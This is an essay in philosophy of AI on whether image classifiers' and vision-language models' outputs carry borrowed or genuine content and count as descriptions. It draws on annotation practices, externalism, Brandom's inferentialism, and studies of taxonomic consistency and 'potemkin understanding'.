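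## What designers, annotators and users contribute

Designers wrote "dog" into the table of class names, annotators sorted the training pictures, and users usually read the output. Perhaps the output's meaning comes entirely from these people. It would then have borrowed content, which is content that a sign has only because people interpret it or have given it a use. For example, a red flag on a beach means that swimming is dangerous only because lifeguards and swimmers treat it as a warning.

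### How a class name gets its application

ImageNet's class names come from WordNet, which researchers at Princeton compiled. The organisers of an annual image-recognition contest picked a thousand of its entries. The list has many dog breeds partly because the organisers replaced 90 classes with breeds in 2012 to test how well programs could make fine distinctions.

To build ImageNet, described in 2009, Jia Deng and colleagues searched the web for pictures of each class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a batch of pictures and a definition with a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the thing defined. Workers were therefore answering a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a Siberian husky in this?", about pictures that a search engine had already returned for huskies, and did not have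 to name what they saw. A worker who could not tell a husky from a malamute might well have said yes to a picture of a malamute.

Workers settled disagreements by voting, and some classes needed more votes than others because people agree more readily on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. For each class, at least ten workers voted on a first sample of pictures. Deng's team used this sample to estimate how likely a picture was to be correctly labelled, given its votes for and against, and then collected votes on each remaining picture until the estimate was high enough. When the team checked 80 classes, an average of 99.7 per cent of the pictures were correctly labelled. But Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6 per cent of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set were mislabelled.

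LIDC-IDRI, a collection of 1,018 lung scans described by Samuel Armato and colleagues in 2011, preserves disagreements between the radiologists who labelled it. Four radiologists marked each scan alone, then reviewed it after seeing the other three's marks, but they did not have to agree. Of the 2,669 spots that at least one radiologist marked as nodules (small lumps) of 3 millimetres or more, all four marked only 928, or 35 per cent.

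The radiologists also rated these nodules from 1 to 5 for likelihood of cancer, assuming the patient was a 60-year-old man who smoked. Engineers building a two-class classifier commonly average the ratings, discard the nodules with averages near 3, and label the rest "benign" or "malignant". The collection has no biopsy result for most of the patients. A training label of "malignant" therefore means that radiologists would have suspected cancer in a patient of that kind, and "suspicious" would be a more accurate class name.

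A doctor who sees the word "malignant" on her screen is unlikely to know how the annotators used it. The output means cancer if its meaning depends on how the reader understands it, but something closer to suspicion if its meaning depends on what the annotators were recording.

### SmartCredit and the causal chain

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that neither a reader's interpretation nor the inside of the network determines what an output means. In their book, *Making AI Intelligible*, they start by observing that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the words people use, and ask how this is possible. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that assesses loan applicants and outputs "high risk" for some of them.

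The book's answer is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker. Hilary Putnam, one of the view's founders, could not tell an elm from a beech but could still use "elm" to talk about elms. If SmartCredit's output is like this, an engineer could trace every weight in the network without learning what "high risk" means.

Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's account of names. Aristotle's parents named him, and other people picked up the name from them and passed it on. Someone today who believes almost nothing true about Aristotle can still refer to him, because her use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to the man. The account requires an event that anchors the name to a thing, and each new speaker must intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for.

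SmartCredit has never taken part in a naming and presumably has no intentions. *Making AI Intelligible* treats both as features of how people happen to refer to things, and looks for something more general that could play the same role. The anchor for "high risk" is the set of training cases that people coded by hand as high risk. Training takes the place of the speaker's intention, because it shapes the network's outputs around those cases. In an image classifier, the anchor for "dog" would be the photographs that annotators gave that label.

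The causal-chain account helps with the disjunction problem. On this account, the annotators' word "dog" already excluded wolves, and the index inherited that exclusion. Similarly, when four radiologists suspect that a harmless nodule on a lung scan is malignant, they are wrong about the nodule, but their word "malignant" still refers to cancer. A classifier trained on their ratings would inherit this meaning and would be mistaken about every harmless nodule that would have fooled them.

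The account is less helpful when the anchor is muddled. For ImageNet's "tiger cat", a chain from the dictionary entry leads to one sort of cat, but a chain from the pictures leads to three. One output can also have two chains. If someone edits the table so that index 0 prints "teapot", the printed word still refers to teapots, as it does elsewhere in English, while the index traces back to photographs of dogs. If the classifier then outputs index 0 for a dog, it seems best to say that the index is right and the printed word is wrong.

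Content with this kind of history comes from people, but so does the content of nearly everything anyone says about Aristotle. If inheriting a meaning were enough to make content merely borrowed, most human words would have only borrowed content too. A defender of Kripke's original account can reply that a human speaker at least intends to use a word as others do. Ostertag (2025), in *LMs and Externalism*, notes that it is hard to say what it could mean for an AI tool to engage in a practice at all, but he adds that some externalists no longer think reference requires deferring to other speakers. On their view, a classifier's outputs could refer even without that intention.

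A bare classifier could then have outputs that are true or false even though the system draws no inferences from them. That would refute the view that all content requires inference, but not the narrower claim that *description* does. A history that explains which property "high risk" stands for doesn't explain how the system could attribute that property to anyone. Cappelen and Dever treat whether SmartCredit applies "high risk" to a particular applicant as a further question, and they answer it with functions of the kind Millikan describes.

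### Which theory for which system?

Kripke's theory could be adapted, but so could others, such as teleosemantics. To choose among them, Cappelen and Dever modify Timothy Williamson's principle that the right account of what people mean is the one that credits them with the most knowledge. SmartCredit may not know anything, so they consider the knowledge of its interpreters instead. On their version, the right theory of content for an AI system is the one that lets the people who rely on the system learn the most.

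The invented test with dogs and wolves is a problem for a simple reading of the principle. The two outputs tracked snow better than they tracked the animals, so someone who takes them to be about snow will be right more often, and the principle seems to imply that they are about snow. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the principle is meant to select a theory for a whole kind of system, not a content for each output, and that being right more often is not the same as knowing more. Also, if each output were about whatever it tracked best, people would have to test each network before they could learn anything from its outputs. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the principle harder to apply, because there is no obvious way to add up knowledge across all the systems and readers involved.

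Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, objects that the proposal leads to an endless series of explanations. On the proposal, a causal chain determines what "high risk" means, and the principle about knowledge determines that causal chains are what matters for SmartCredit. But then something should determine that this principle is the right one, and so on. Cappelen and Dever accept the endless series, adding only that people can grasp a limited part of it in practice. Eklund doubts that the series exists. He suggests that the principle about knowledge may simply be a very general theory of meaning, from which narrower theories follow for particular languages. If he is right, the proposal has one fewer level of explanation, but its conclusion about SmartCredit would be the same.

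Eklund's other, deeper objection is that AI systems may appear to have contents only because it is useful to talk as if they did. For example, a driver might say that her satnav thinks she is in the river, but a theory of content doesn't have to make this true. Eklund adds that Swampman, the accidental copy of Donald Davidson, is in some ways a better test case than AI, because he is so much like a person that it is hard to deny that he has thoughts.

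The objection is strong against the claim that index 0 has content of its own, but weaker against the same claim about the printed word. "Malignant" has a meaning in English, whatever produced this instance of it, and doctors can find out that it was the wrong word for a nodule.

Inherited content can also differ considerably from what the network has learned to detect, even when the class name is familiar. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that the right theories of content for AI systems will be somewhat alien to us. Eklund discusses one of their examples, in which the crucial factor a system has identified is a disease nobody has detected or named. Suppose a lung classifier reaches its high scores by responding to a faint texture unknown to medicine. Its output means "malignant" if its history determines its content, but if what it tracks determines its content, the output means a property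 for which we have no word.

### A squawk and a witness

SkinVision is a phone app that assesses photographs of moles for the risk of skin cancer. *Making AI Intelligible* contains a dialogue about who says "73%" when the app returns that figure. The app's makers are one candidate, but none of them has seen the mole or has an opinion about it. A rival view is that nobody says anything and the figure is only evidence, as a rash is evidence of measles. A doctor can learn from a rash without supposing that it has content.

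Brandom makes this view more precise by comparing a parrot with a human witness. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) point to the comparison, which appears in a footnote, in *The Testimony Gap*. The parrot's squawk, like the click of a photocell, is only a reliable sign of something red. When a person reports something red, we can also use *what she says* as a premise, namely that the thing is red. With the parrot, our premise is only that it squawked, and we need a further belief about parrots to infer the colour.

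The difference comes from the commitment a person undertakes when she makes a claim. If she says that a coin is pure copper, she is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, even if she has thought of neither. She also becomes answerable for the claim, so others may ask for her reasons. If she has good ones, such as a test result or the word of someone reliable, she is entitled to the claim. Her listeners can then rely on it in their own reasoning and refer anyone who challenges them to her.

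Commitments extend to action. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and leave. The child has not grasped what saying this commits a speaker to, and nobody calls the fire brigade because of it.

Now suppose a radiologist looks at a lung scan and her screen shows "malignant, 0.93". If she treats this as she would a photocell, she has to know how the output goes with cancer, and that depends on where she works. Suppose engineers checked the probabilities on a collection in which half the nodules were malignant, and found that 93 per cent of those with a score of 0.93 were. Such a score multiplies the odds of cancer by

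0.93 / 0.07 ≈ 13.3

The score raises the probability of cancer to about 60 per cent in a clinic where one nodule in ten is malignant, but only to about 12 per cent in a screening programme where one in a hundred is. These figures assume that malignant nodules look alike in all three groups, and that harmless ones do too. The radiologist would make a serious mistake if she took "0.93" as a premise about the nodule in front of her.

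By contrast, a colleague who says "I'm 93 per cent sure that's malignant" is supposed to have allowed for the kind of patient she is looking at. If she forgot that this is a screening programme, the radiologist can point it out, and the colleague should lower her figure or explain why not.

Someone could object that people also judge how reliable witnesses are. The radiologist may know that this colleague overdiagnoses cancer, and discount the colleague's opinion much as she would discount the score. Brandom can accept that a witness can serve as an instrument in this way. An instrument still can't serve as a witness, because the radiologist can't ask it to justify or withdraw anything.

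Sparrow and Flenady draw the stronger conclusion that machines cannot assert anything, and that their outputs are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for them. They reason that asserting something is an action for which one is responsible, and nearly everyone agrees that machines cannot be held responsible for what they do. In practice someone, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for the outputs already, so it is easy to miss that the machine itself has asserted nothing.

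"Worthless" seems too strong. Nobody vouches for tree rings, but they are good evidence of a tree's age. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person might watch a machine for a while, conclude that it tracks something, and form beliefs on that basis, provided she takes responsibility for doing so. Their argument is better read as being about who is responsible for a belief than about whether there is evidence for it.

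Sparrow and Flenady also say that the outputs lack conceptual content. This doesn't follow from the point about responsibility. Even if a machine cannot assert that a nodule is malignant, the word "malignant" in its output may still have its ordinary English meaning. They mention *Making AI Intelligible* as a book-length alternative to their view but defer discussion of its arguments.

### Sophisticated tools or participants?

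In 2021, Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell, whom Sparrow and Flenady credit with discussing some of the same issues, asked whether AI systems had entered what Sellars called the space of reasons, where people justify what they say. It can look as if they have, because "Amazon recommended it to me" is not a strange reply to someone who asks how you know you will like a book. A phone app that finds nothing worrying in a picture of your skin also seems to make a knowledge claim, and you might cancel an appointment because of it.

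But these systems do not follow the rules. You can ask a bookseller why she recommended a book, and tell her afterwards that she was wrong about the ending. Heinrichs and Knell think the lack of such an exchange explains why some people find automated advice alienating. In their view, the system was never a participant. It cannot undertake commitments, so it cannot make knowledge claims, and we should regard it as a very sophisticated tool. People say that a thermometer "says" it is 21.8 degrees without concluding that it has opinions. We are more easily misled about neural networks because they find patterns that we cannot.

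They think this could change, and they allow that the space of reasons may not have a sharp boundary. A dog that barks at a stranger gives its owner a reason to lock the door, although the dog cannot explain why it barked and nobody seriously blames it for a false alarm.

Heinrichs and Knell also draw a practical conclusion for doctors. When a patient asks for the reasons behind a diagnosis, the doctor can cite a temperature or a sound in the stethoscope, which she can check, but she cannot check a deep network in this way. If nobody can, they suggest, perhaps she should not treat its output as evidence at all.

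That is a stricter standard than is usual in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and its record was enough to justify doing so. Sparrow and Flenady are more lenient, suggesting it may be enough that someone whose judgement her peers respect has watched the system over time and found it reliable, as long as the people affected can also question how others use it. For example, a police force that relies on a predictive system to decide whom to arrest has to answer for that use as well as for the system's accuracy.

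Marchettoni (2025) also focuses on the complexity of neural networks when he attacks such accounts in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*. He uses Brandom's own theory to argue that even an extremely complex system can be a rational agent if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. Human brains are complicated too, and people accept one another's reasons without inspecting the neurons. He thinks this also reopens the debate about how transparent algorithms need to be.

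Marchettoni's point about complexity seems right, but Heinrichs and Knell's case doesn't depend on complexity alone. They use it mainly to explain why people mistake the tool for a speaker. They deny that it is one because it cannot undertake commitments, and they doubt that performing well in conversation would show otherwise. The disagreement is therefore about whether taking part in conversation well enough is the same as being bound by its rules, and it matters most for systems that can at least appear to take part, such as language models.

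Both sides give the same answer about a bare classifier. It returns "malignant, 0.93" and cannot respond when the radiologist asks why. Engineers can add a program that highlights the parts of the scan that raised the score, much as Ribeiro's team did for photos of wolves and huskies. This helps the radiologist judge whether to trust the score. But the radiologist, not the classifier, treats a highlighted rib as a bad reason to suspect cancer, and her judgment does not change the score.

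### Who describes the nodule?

Suppose the radiologist considers the score, the scan and the patient's history. She writes in her report that the nodule is probably malignant and that a surgeon should take a sample. The nodule now has a description, which could be attributed to the output, the radiologist, or the two together.

The best argument that a classifier's output describes something compares it to a sentence in a book. A sentence in a medical textbook describes a kind of tumour, even though the book cannot reason. It does so because people who know English reason with its words, and they reason with "malignant" on a screen in the same way. So the output may already be a description before a radiologist reads it.

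"Malignant" is a descriptive word, but it describes the nodule being classified only if someone applies it to that nodule. Being made of English words is not enough, because a parrot's squawk can be too. A textbook has an author who applied the words to the tumour and can be criticised for it. The annotators applied "malignant" to other people's nodules years ago, and so far nobody has applied it to this one.

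That suggests that only the radiologist describes. If the engineers replaced the printed word with an amber light, and she knew what the light correlated with, she could write the same report for the same reasons. The stickers in Brandom's attic don't show that a coloured mark can describe by itself once a reader knows its consequences, because the boxes' owner had decided which to throw away and marked them accordingly. A person who learns the code recovers what he had in mind, but there is no such person behind the amber light.

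The third answer appeals to Brandom's formula that description is classification with consequences. On this view, the network might supply the classification and the radiologist the consequences. That could be a fair account of how the work gets done, especially when she is busy and barely glances at the scan, but it is a poor account of who is describing. A surveyor and her theodolite both contribute to measuring a hill, but the surveyor's report describes the hill, and the theodolite can't revise it. If the radiologist learns that the patient had pneumonia last month, which can leave harmless shadows on a scan, she may take back what she wrote, whereas nothing corresponding happens in the network.

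The radiologist describes the nodule, using the classifier's output as part of her evidence. The content that the printed word gets from designers, annotators and users is enough to make it right or wrong about a nodule, but not enough to make it a description, because all the reasoning that would require takes place in the person who reads it.

A doctor can commit herself to a report without much reasoning. If she signs fifty reports without looking at them, she is committed to all fifty, much as people are bound by contracts they haven't read. A hospital could go further and automatically send a letter to every patient whose scan scores above 0.9, without any doctor considering the nodule. It would then have committed itself in advance to whatever the network returned, and the letter would describe the patient's nodule on the hospital's behalf. A patient who turned out to be healthy would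 be right to complain to the hospital, and "The machine said so" would be a poor reply. Sparrow and Flenady explain why with a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell. The reply offers an excuse for having made the claim, but the patient wanted a reason to believe it.

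## Language models used as classifiers

A chatbot that accepts pictures can answer "dog" when shown a photograph, as the three-class network does. If someone then asks whether the animal is a mammal, the chatbot can answer that too. It seems to draw a conclusion from its own classification, which a bare classifier can't do, but a system could answer both questions without the second answer depending on the first. Philosophers who share Brandom's view of meaning disagree about whether such systems infer anything.

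### Matching pictures to names

Some systems, such as OpenAI's CLIP (2021), use words but cannot converse. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Engineers train them together on captioned pictures, so that each picture's list ends up close to the list for its own caption and far from the lists for other captions. To classify a new picture, CLIP encodes the picture and all the class names, then picks the name whose list is closest to the picture's.

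Suppose each list has only two numbers and a length of 1, so that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products measures how close they are. A photograph of a dog gives (0.8, 0.6), and the three names score as follows:

- dog (0.6, 0.8): 0.8×0.6 + 0.6×0.8 = 0.96
- wolf (1, 0): 0.8×1 + 0.6×0 = 0.80
- cat (0, 1): 0.8×0 + 0.6×1 = 0.60

Now suppose an engineer replaces the name "dog" with "teapot", which the text network encodes as (−0.6, 0.8). "Teapot" scores 0, so the output changes to "wolf". In an ordinary classifier, the same change would affect only the printed word, as the permutation proof showed, but here the name is part of the input. The order of the names still makes no difference. Because the scores depend on the wording, ImageNet's two classes called "crane" would always get the same score, and an engineer would have to write something like "crane, a bird" to separate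 them.

This connects the output to the word "dog" more closely than a table of names does. The word itself helps determine the result because of how people used it in captions.

Still, such a system infers nothing from the label "dog". If an engineer then has it choose among "mammal", "bird" and "fish", it compares the picture with those three names without using the earlier result.

### From species to family

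A vision-language model includes a language model that can use its own earlier output. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) describe the usual design in *The LLM Bottleneck*. A visual encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then produces text a piece at a time. If it produces "dog", that word becomes part of its input for the text that follows. No part of the three-class network receives index 0 in this way.

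Tan's team tested whether such models classify consistently at different levels of a taxonomy. They wrote about a million multiple-choice questions, each asking for a picture's category at one level, such as order, family or species. The three wrong options were the ones that an image-text matching model had scored closest to the picture. A model got credit for the whole path only if it was right at every level. These are some of the results for animals, with six levels:

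| Model | Right species | Right at every level | Right at every level, among pictures with the right species | Right at every level, given the species name and no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (image-text matching) | 24% | 1% | 4% | – |
| BioCLIP 2 (image-text matching, for biology) | 96% | 42% | 44% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41% | 19% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 43% | 67% | 97% |

BioCLIP 2 identified the species correctly in almost every picture, but for more than half of those pictures it got at least one broader taxonomic level wrong. We would expect this from a system that answers each question separately.

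The smaller Qwen model often lacked the knowledge it needed, since it failed almost as often when it had the species name as when it had the picture. Training on pictures doesn't seem to be the cause. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen's language component did better on these text questions than the original language model it came from. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) likewise credits such training with helping models use what they know about categories. Simple statistical classifiers could also read the right plant categories from the deeper layers of Qwen's language component almost perfectly, so the information may have been there without affecting the answers. (The researchers trained these classifiers on the taxonomy, so some of the knowledge may have been the classifiers' own.)

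Given the name of a species, GPT-4o was right at every level 97 per cent of the time. Given a picture whose species it could identify, it was right at every level only 67 per cent of the time. So it could usually work out which larger groups a species belongs to from a name like "anemone fish", but it often chose groups that didn't fit the species it had identified in a picture. In some of these cases it must have guessed the species by luck, since there were only four options. The questions were also separate, so GPT-4o did not have its answer about the species when it chose the family.

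In *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, Li, Zheng and Ling (2026) came closer to testing whether a model can use a classification as a premise. They trained a Qwen model to list a plant's whole taxonomy from a photograph. When the model got the species right, it got the rest of the list right 79 per cent of the time. When they supplied the correct species along with the photograph, this rose to 99.5 per cent.

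They then built a system that first names the species, then answers every question with that name in its input. It was right at every level for 63 per cent of plants, compared with 50 per cent without the naming step and 18 per cent for the original model. The name the system produced therefore influenced its later answers.

In an earlier attempt, Li's team used only plants to train the model to recite the full list before answering. The model then began every list with "Plantae", the plant kingdom, even for animals, and its whole-path score on animals fell from 20 per cent to 4. It was much like a parrot that follows every "That's red" with "That's coloured", except that what the model added by habit was often false.

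Scores for everyday objects are harder to interpret. GPT-4o picked the right specific class for 86 per cent of ImageNet's artefacts but was right at every level for only 28 per cent. Li and colleagues left the artefact questions out of their own tests because many had more than one defensible answer. For a desktop computer, the options might include "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", but only "machine" would count as correct.

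Consistency of this kind is also not much evidence of understanding by itself. A classifier with a label relation graph never contradicts its taxonomy, so it would score higher than GPT-4o by this measure. Unlike such a classifier, a language model can address questions nobody built into a graph, such as whether the dog in the picture would bark. These tests don't cover such defeasible inferences.

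### Defining a concept and applying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether language models can apply the concepts they define correctly. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

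The study starts from the idea that people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly and also write bad haikus. Let f be an interpretation of a concept, which marks each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

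if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Mancoridis et al. treat a correct definition as a keystone, meaning that a person who gets it right has understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it gets the keystone right but its interpretation of the concept differs elsewhere from the correct one, f*.

The models' definitions were correct 94 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, the average "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for producing and editing them. The researchers doubled the error rate on tasks where guessing would be right half the time, so these rates are not the shares of wrong answers. In the table's caption they mention the doubling only for judging examples, but *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, reproduces figures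 about half as large for all three tasks, at 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. The models therefore seem to have been wrong about a quarter of the time, which is bad but much better than guessing.

The post also objects that the study had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. But some of the psychology examples came from Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were overreacting, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might not recognize it in such a post.

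Another of the study's tests checks a model only against its own output. The researchers had a model produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query which of the two it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. So some models often contradicted their own use of a concept, while others rarely did.

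For Brandom, someone can have a concept and still fail to apply its definition, because people are committed to many consequences that they fail to draw. Whether a mistake can be recognized and corrected matters more. In the study's opening example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the result rhymed, it answered no. A parrot can't check its output like this, though it would be more impressive if the model had done so before finishing the poem.

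Better models have since replaced all seven. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a small study from July 2026, suggests that the gap between stating a rule and using it had narrowed but not closed. Three models had to work out the rules of invented worlds and then rewrite them in a usable form. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials, and in the other two it dropped or distorted a rule it had already stated correctly. GPT-5.5 got the content of the rules right in all five, but three of its rule sets were repetitive or poorly connected. Fifteen trials are too few to show much about how often such lapses occur.

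### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best of the five reached 92 per cent. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

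Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent answers all right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). Kelly's team also selected for harder questions, keeping only those descended from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test from the same month, found counting hardest. No model, including GPT-6 Astra, got more than 27.5 per cent of its counting questions right.

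In Dummett's terms, these models seem weaker on the circumstances of application than on the consequences. For example, a current model can explain at length what follows from there being four mugs on a table, but still count five mugs when there are four. The owner of Brandom's wand was in the opposite position, able to tell when a term applied but not what followed from it.

A person who answers a question with "four" and later with "five" has to give up one of the answers. A language model's earlier answers can constrain its later ones within a conversation, but not across separate conversations, because the model has no access to one conversation while answering in another. If its answers conflict across conversations, only someone who keeps a record of them can notice the conflict and hold the model to what it said.

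### A model with one word to say

Suppose an engineer gives a vision-language model a photograph of a dog, asks for a one-word reply, and gets "dog". Researchers often use models this way. For example, *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) gives models a picture, a caption that may be false and a list of five classes, and asks for a single word or phrase. Someone who saw only the replies could not distinguish them from a bare classifier's output.

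An answer can describe something even if whoever gives it never draws a conclusion from it. A woman who writes "dog" on a quiz sheet and goes home has described the animal, because she could have told us that it was not a cat and would have crossed out her answer if someone had pointed to its gills. So a language model's reply of "dog" is not a mere label just because the model stops there.

The alternative is that the inferential role belongs to the system that could have gone on, and that a particular output has the role only as a product of that system. This seems right, but "could have" needs some care, since almost anything could do more if engineers rebuilt it. We can compare three ways of limiting the model to one word:

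- The engineer tells it to answer in one word. Without the instruction, the same weights would produce further answers.
- She reads off only the scores for "dog", "wolf" and "cat" and discards everything else. The weights are still unchanged, and she can ask another question whenever she likes.
- She uses distillation to train a small network to match the model's three scores, and then deletes the model. The small network has nothing to go on with.

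The small network might return the same word as the original model for every photograph anyone ever shows it. By Brandom's standard, its output would still be only a label, while the original model's might be a description. Whether an output is a description therefore depends on more than the output itself, and no test of one-word answers alone could detect the difference.

The system's later answers must also depend on its having classified this animal as a dog; being able to talk about dogs is not enough. Otherwise the model would be like CLIP, returning to the picture for each new question. An engineer could test this by changing "dog" to "lizard" in the conversation record and then asking whether the animal lays eggs. If the answer never changes, the classification had no effect on it. If the model always answers as though the animal were a lizard, the classification affects later answers,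 but the picture can no longer correct it. The best result would be for the model to answer that the animal is a dog and that the earlier reply was a mistake, because it would then be treating the reply as something that supports conclusions and that evidence can overturn.

Li's experiment is a partial version of this test, since supplying the species changed the model's later answers. But Li supplied only correct names, so the experiment could not show whether a wrong name would also have changed them.

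This makes the word's status depend on things that never happen. A critic could object to that, but the same is true of dispositions in general. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and two identical-looking glasses can differ in fragility because of how their makers cooled them.

### Patterns and norms

Some philosophers deny that a language model draws inferences, even if its answers depend on one another in all the ways inference would require. The model learned which words follow which in a large amount of text, whereas an inference is supposed to be something one can get right or wrong. The dispute is over whether mastering those patterns is enough for drawing inferences.

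Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that Brandom's theory suits language models unusually well. Most theories of meaning begin with how words relate to things or with what speakers intend, and it is doubtful whether a model trained on text has either. Brandom begins with relations among sentences and with norms that people set for one another. Arai and Tsugawa find these norms in the later stages of training, when people compare pairs of answers. A separate network r learns to score answers by reducing

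L = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the question, y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the other answer, and σ is the sigmoid function. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31; if the scores are reversed, it is about 1.31. Engineers then adjust the language model to give answers that score well, so people's judgements of better and worse shape what it produces.

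This shows that norms influenced how the model was made, but not that the model follows them. Annotators' judgements also shaped the three-class network. Arai and Tsugawa's argument against the rival view, that meaning consists in truth conditions, is even weaker. They reject that view for language models because it would imply that the models produce language without meaning. They find this counterintuitive, but their opponents believe it.

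The 2026 article *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* uses Brandom to reach the opposite conclusion. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, sets out and extends the article's argument, which relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits one. Brandom rejects "regularism", his name for the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly, because a regularity alone cannot make any act a mistake. Children learn language from people who treat what the children say as right or wrong and hold them to it. On this view, a language model learns statistical regularities, and human feedback in training only adds more of them.

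Sambrotta concludes that chatbots simulate assertion. He objects to the idea that they assert things on someone else's behalf, because usually nobody in particular is responsible for what they produce. He also rejects the suggestion that they are partway to asserting, like small children, because he thinks they respond to a different kind of norm. He proposes calling their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but lack the commitments.

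The argument against regularism is about what makes something a norm. It doesn't show that a system built from regularities cannot follow norms. Neurons also fire according to regularities, and Marchettoni's point that people accept one another's reasons without inspecting their brains applies here. Sambrotta grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and withdraw claims when prompted. If that isn't responding to norms, we need to know what a child does beyond this. Sambrotta's answer is that the child has a status which no behaviour can establish.

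Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that in any exchange with a language model, only people decide what counts as correct, only people are accountable, and an output has only the standing that people give it. In his view, more capable models would not change this, because standing is a position within a practice, not an ability. To hold that position, a participant must be open to challenge and sanction and must bear the consequences of losing its entitlements. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

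Fenoglio may well be right about accountability. But if standing is independent of ability, a system's lack of standing cannot show that it fails to grasp what follows from what. Courts have at times refused to hear testimony from whole classes of people who could describe what they had seen as well as anyone. Fenoglio could reply that these people still held one another to account outside the courtroom, which language models do not do. That would explain why they had standing somewhere, but their ability to tell what followed from "The barn is on fire" seems separate from that standing.

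In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) reply to Anders Søgaard, who holds that machines can master inferential semantics (the valid inferences among words and sentences) and that a machine with sensors could also learn what words refer to. They answer that relations of meaning among human words exist because people use the words to talk about the world. Writing preserves only a trace of this, as patterns among symbols. They say that calling those patterns "inferential semantics" is like defining flying as moving through the air and then claiming to fly by jumping up and down.

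Landgrebe and Smith's position resembles Fodor's view that understanding comes before inference. They also agree with Sellars about bare classifiers, since they hold that classification has nothing to do with semantics. But they describe inference as "an exclusively human capability", and they support the claim that machines could never acquire it mainly by citing their own book, where they argue that nobody can model will or consciousness mathematically. The article offers little reason to accept this conclusion to someone who doubts that inferring requires a will. It also concerns models trained on text. A vision-language model that withdraws "lizard" after processing the picture again is responding to more than patterns among words, though Landgrebe and Smith would presumably call the picture just another string of symbols.

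Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) make a proposal that depends less on one's theory of norms. In *How LLMs Might Think*, they suggest that if language models think at all, they only associate. Association can take someone from "salt" to "pepper" without the first being a reason to believe the second. They distinguish inference from association by what can change the transition. Reasons can change an inference, but only other kinds of intervention, such as retraining, can change an association. They argue that all of language models' transitions are associations.

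Suppose a model answers from a photograph that an animal barks, then is told that it is a basenji and answers that it probably doesn't. The answer changed without retraining, in response to a sentence that a person would offer as a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues could say that the longer text only set off a different association. To decide between these descriptions, we would have to vary the new information in ways the training text is unlikely to have covered, for example by inventing a breed that barks only at water, and see whether the model's answers change to match. A model that passed many such tests might still lack the standing that Fenoglio describes, but it would be hard to maintain that its "dog" was only a label.
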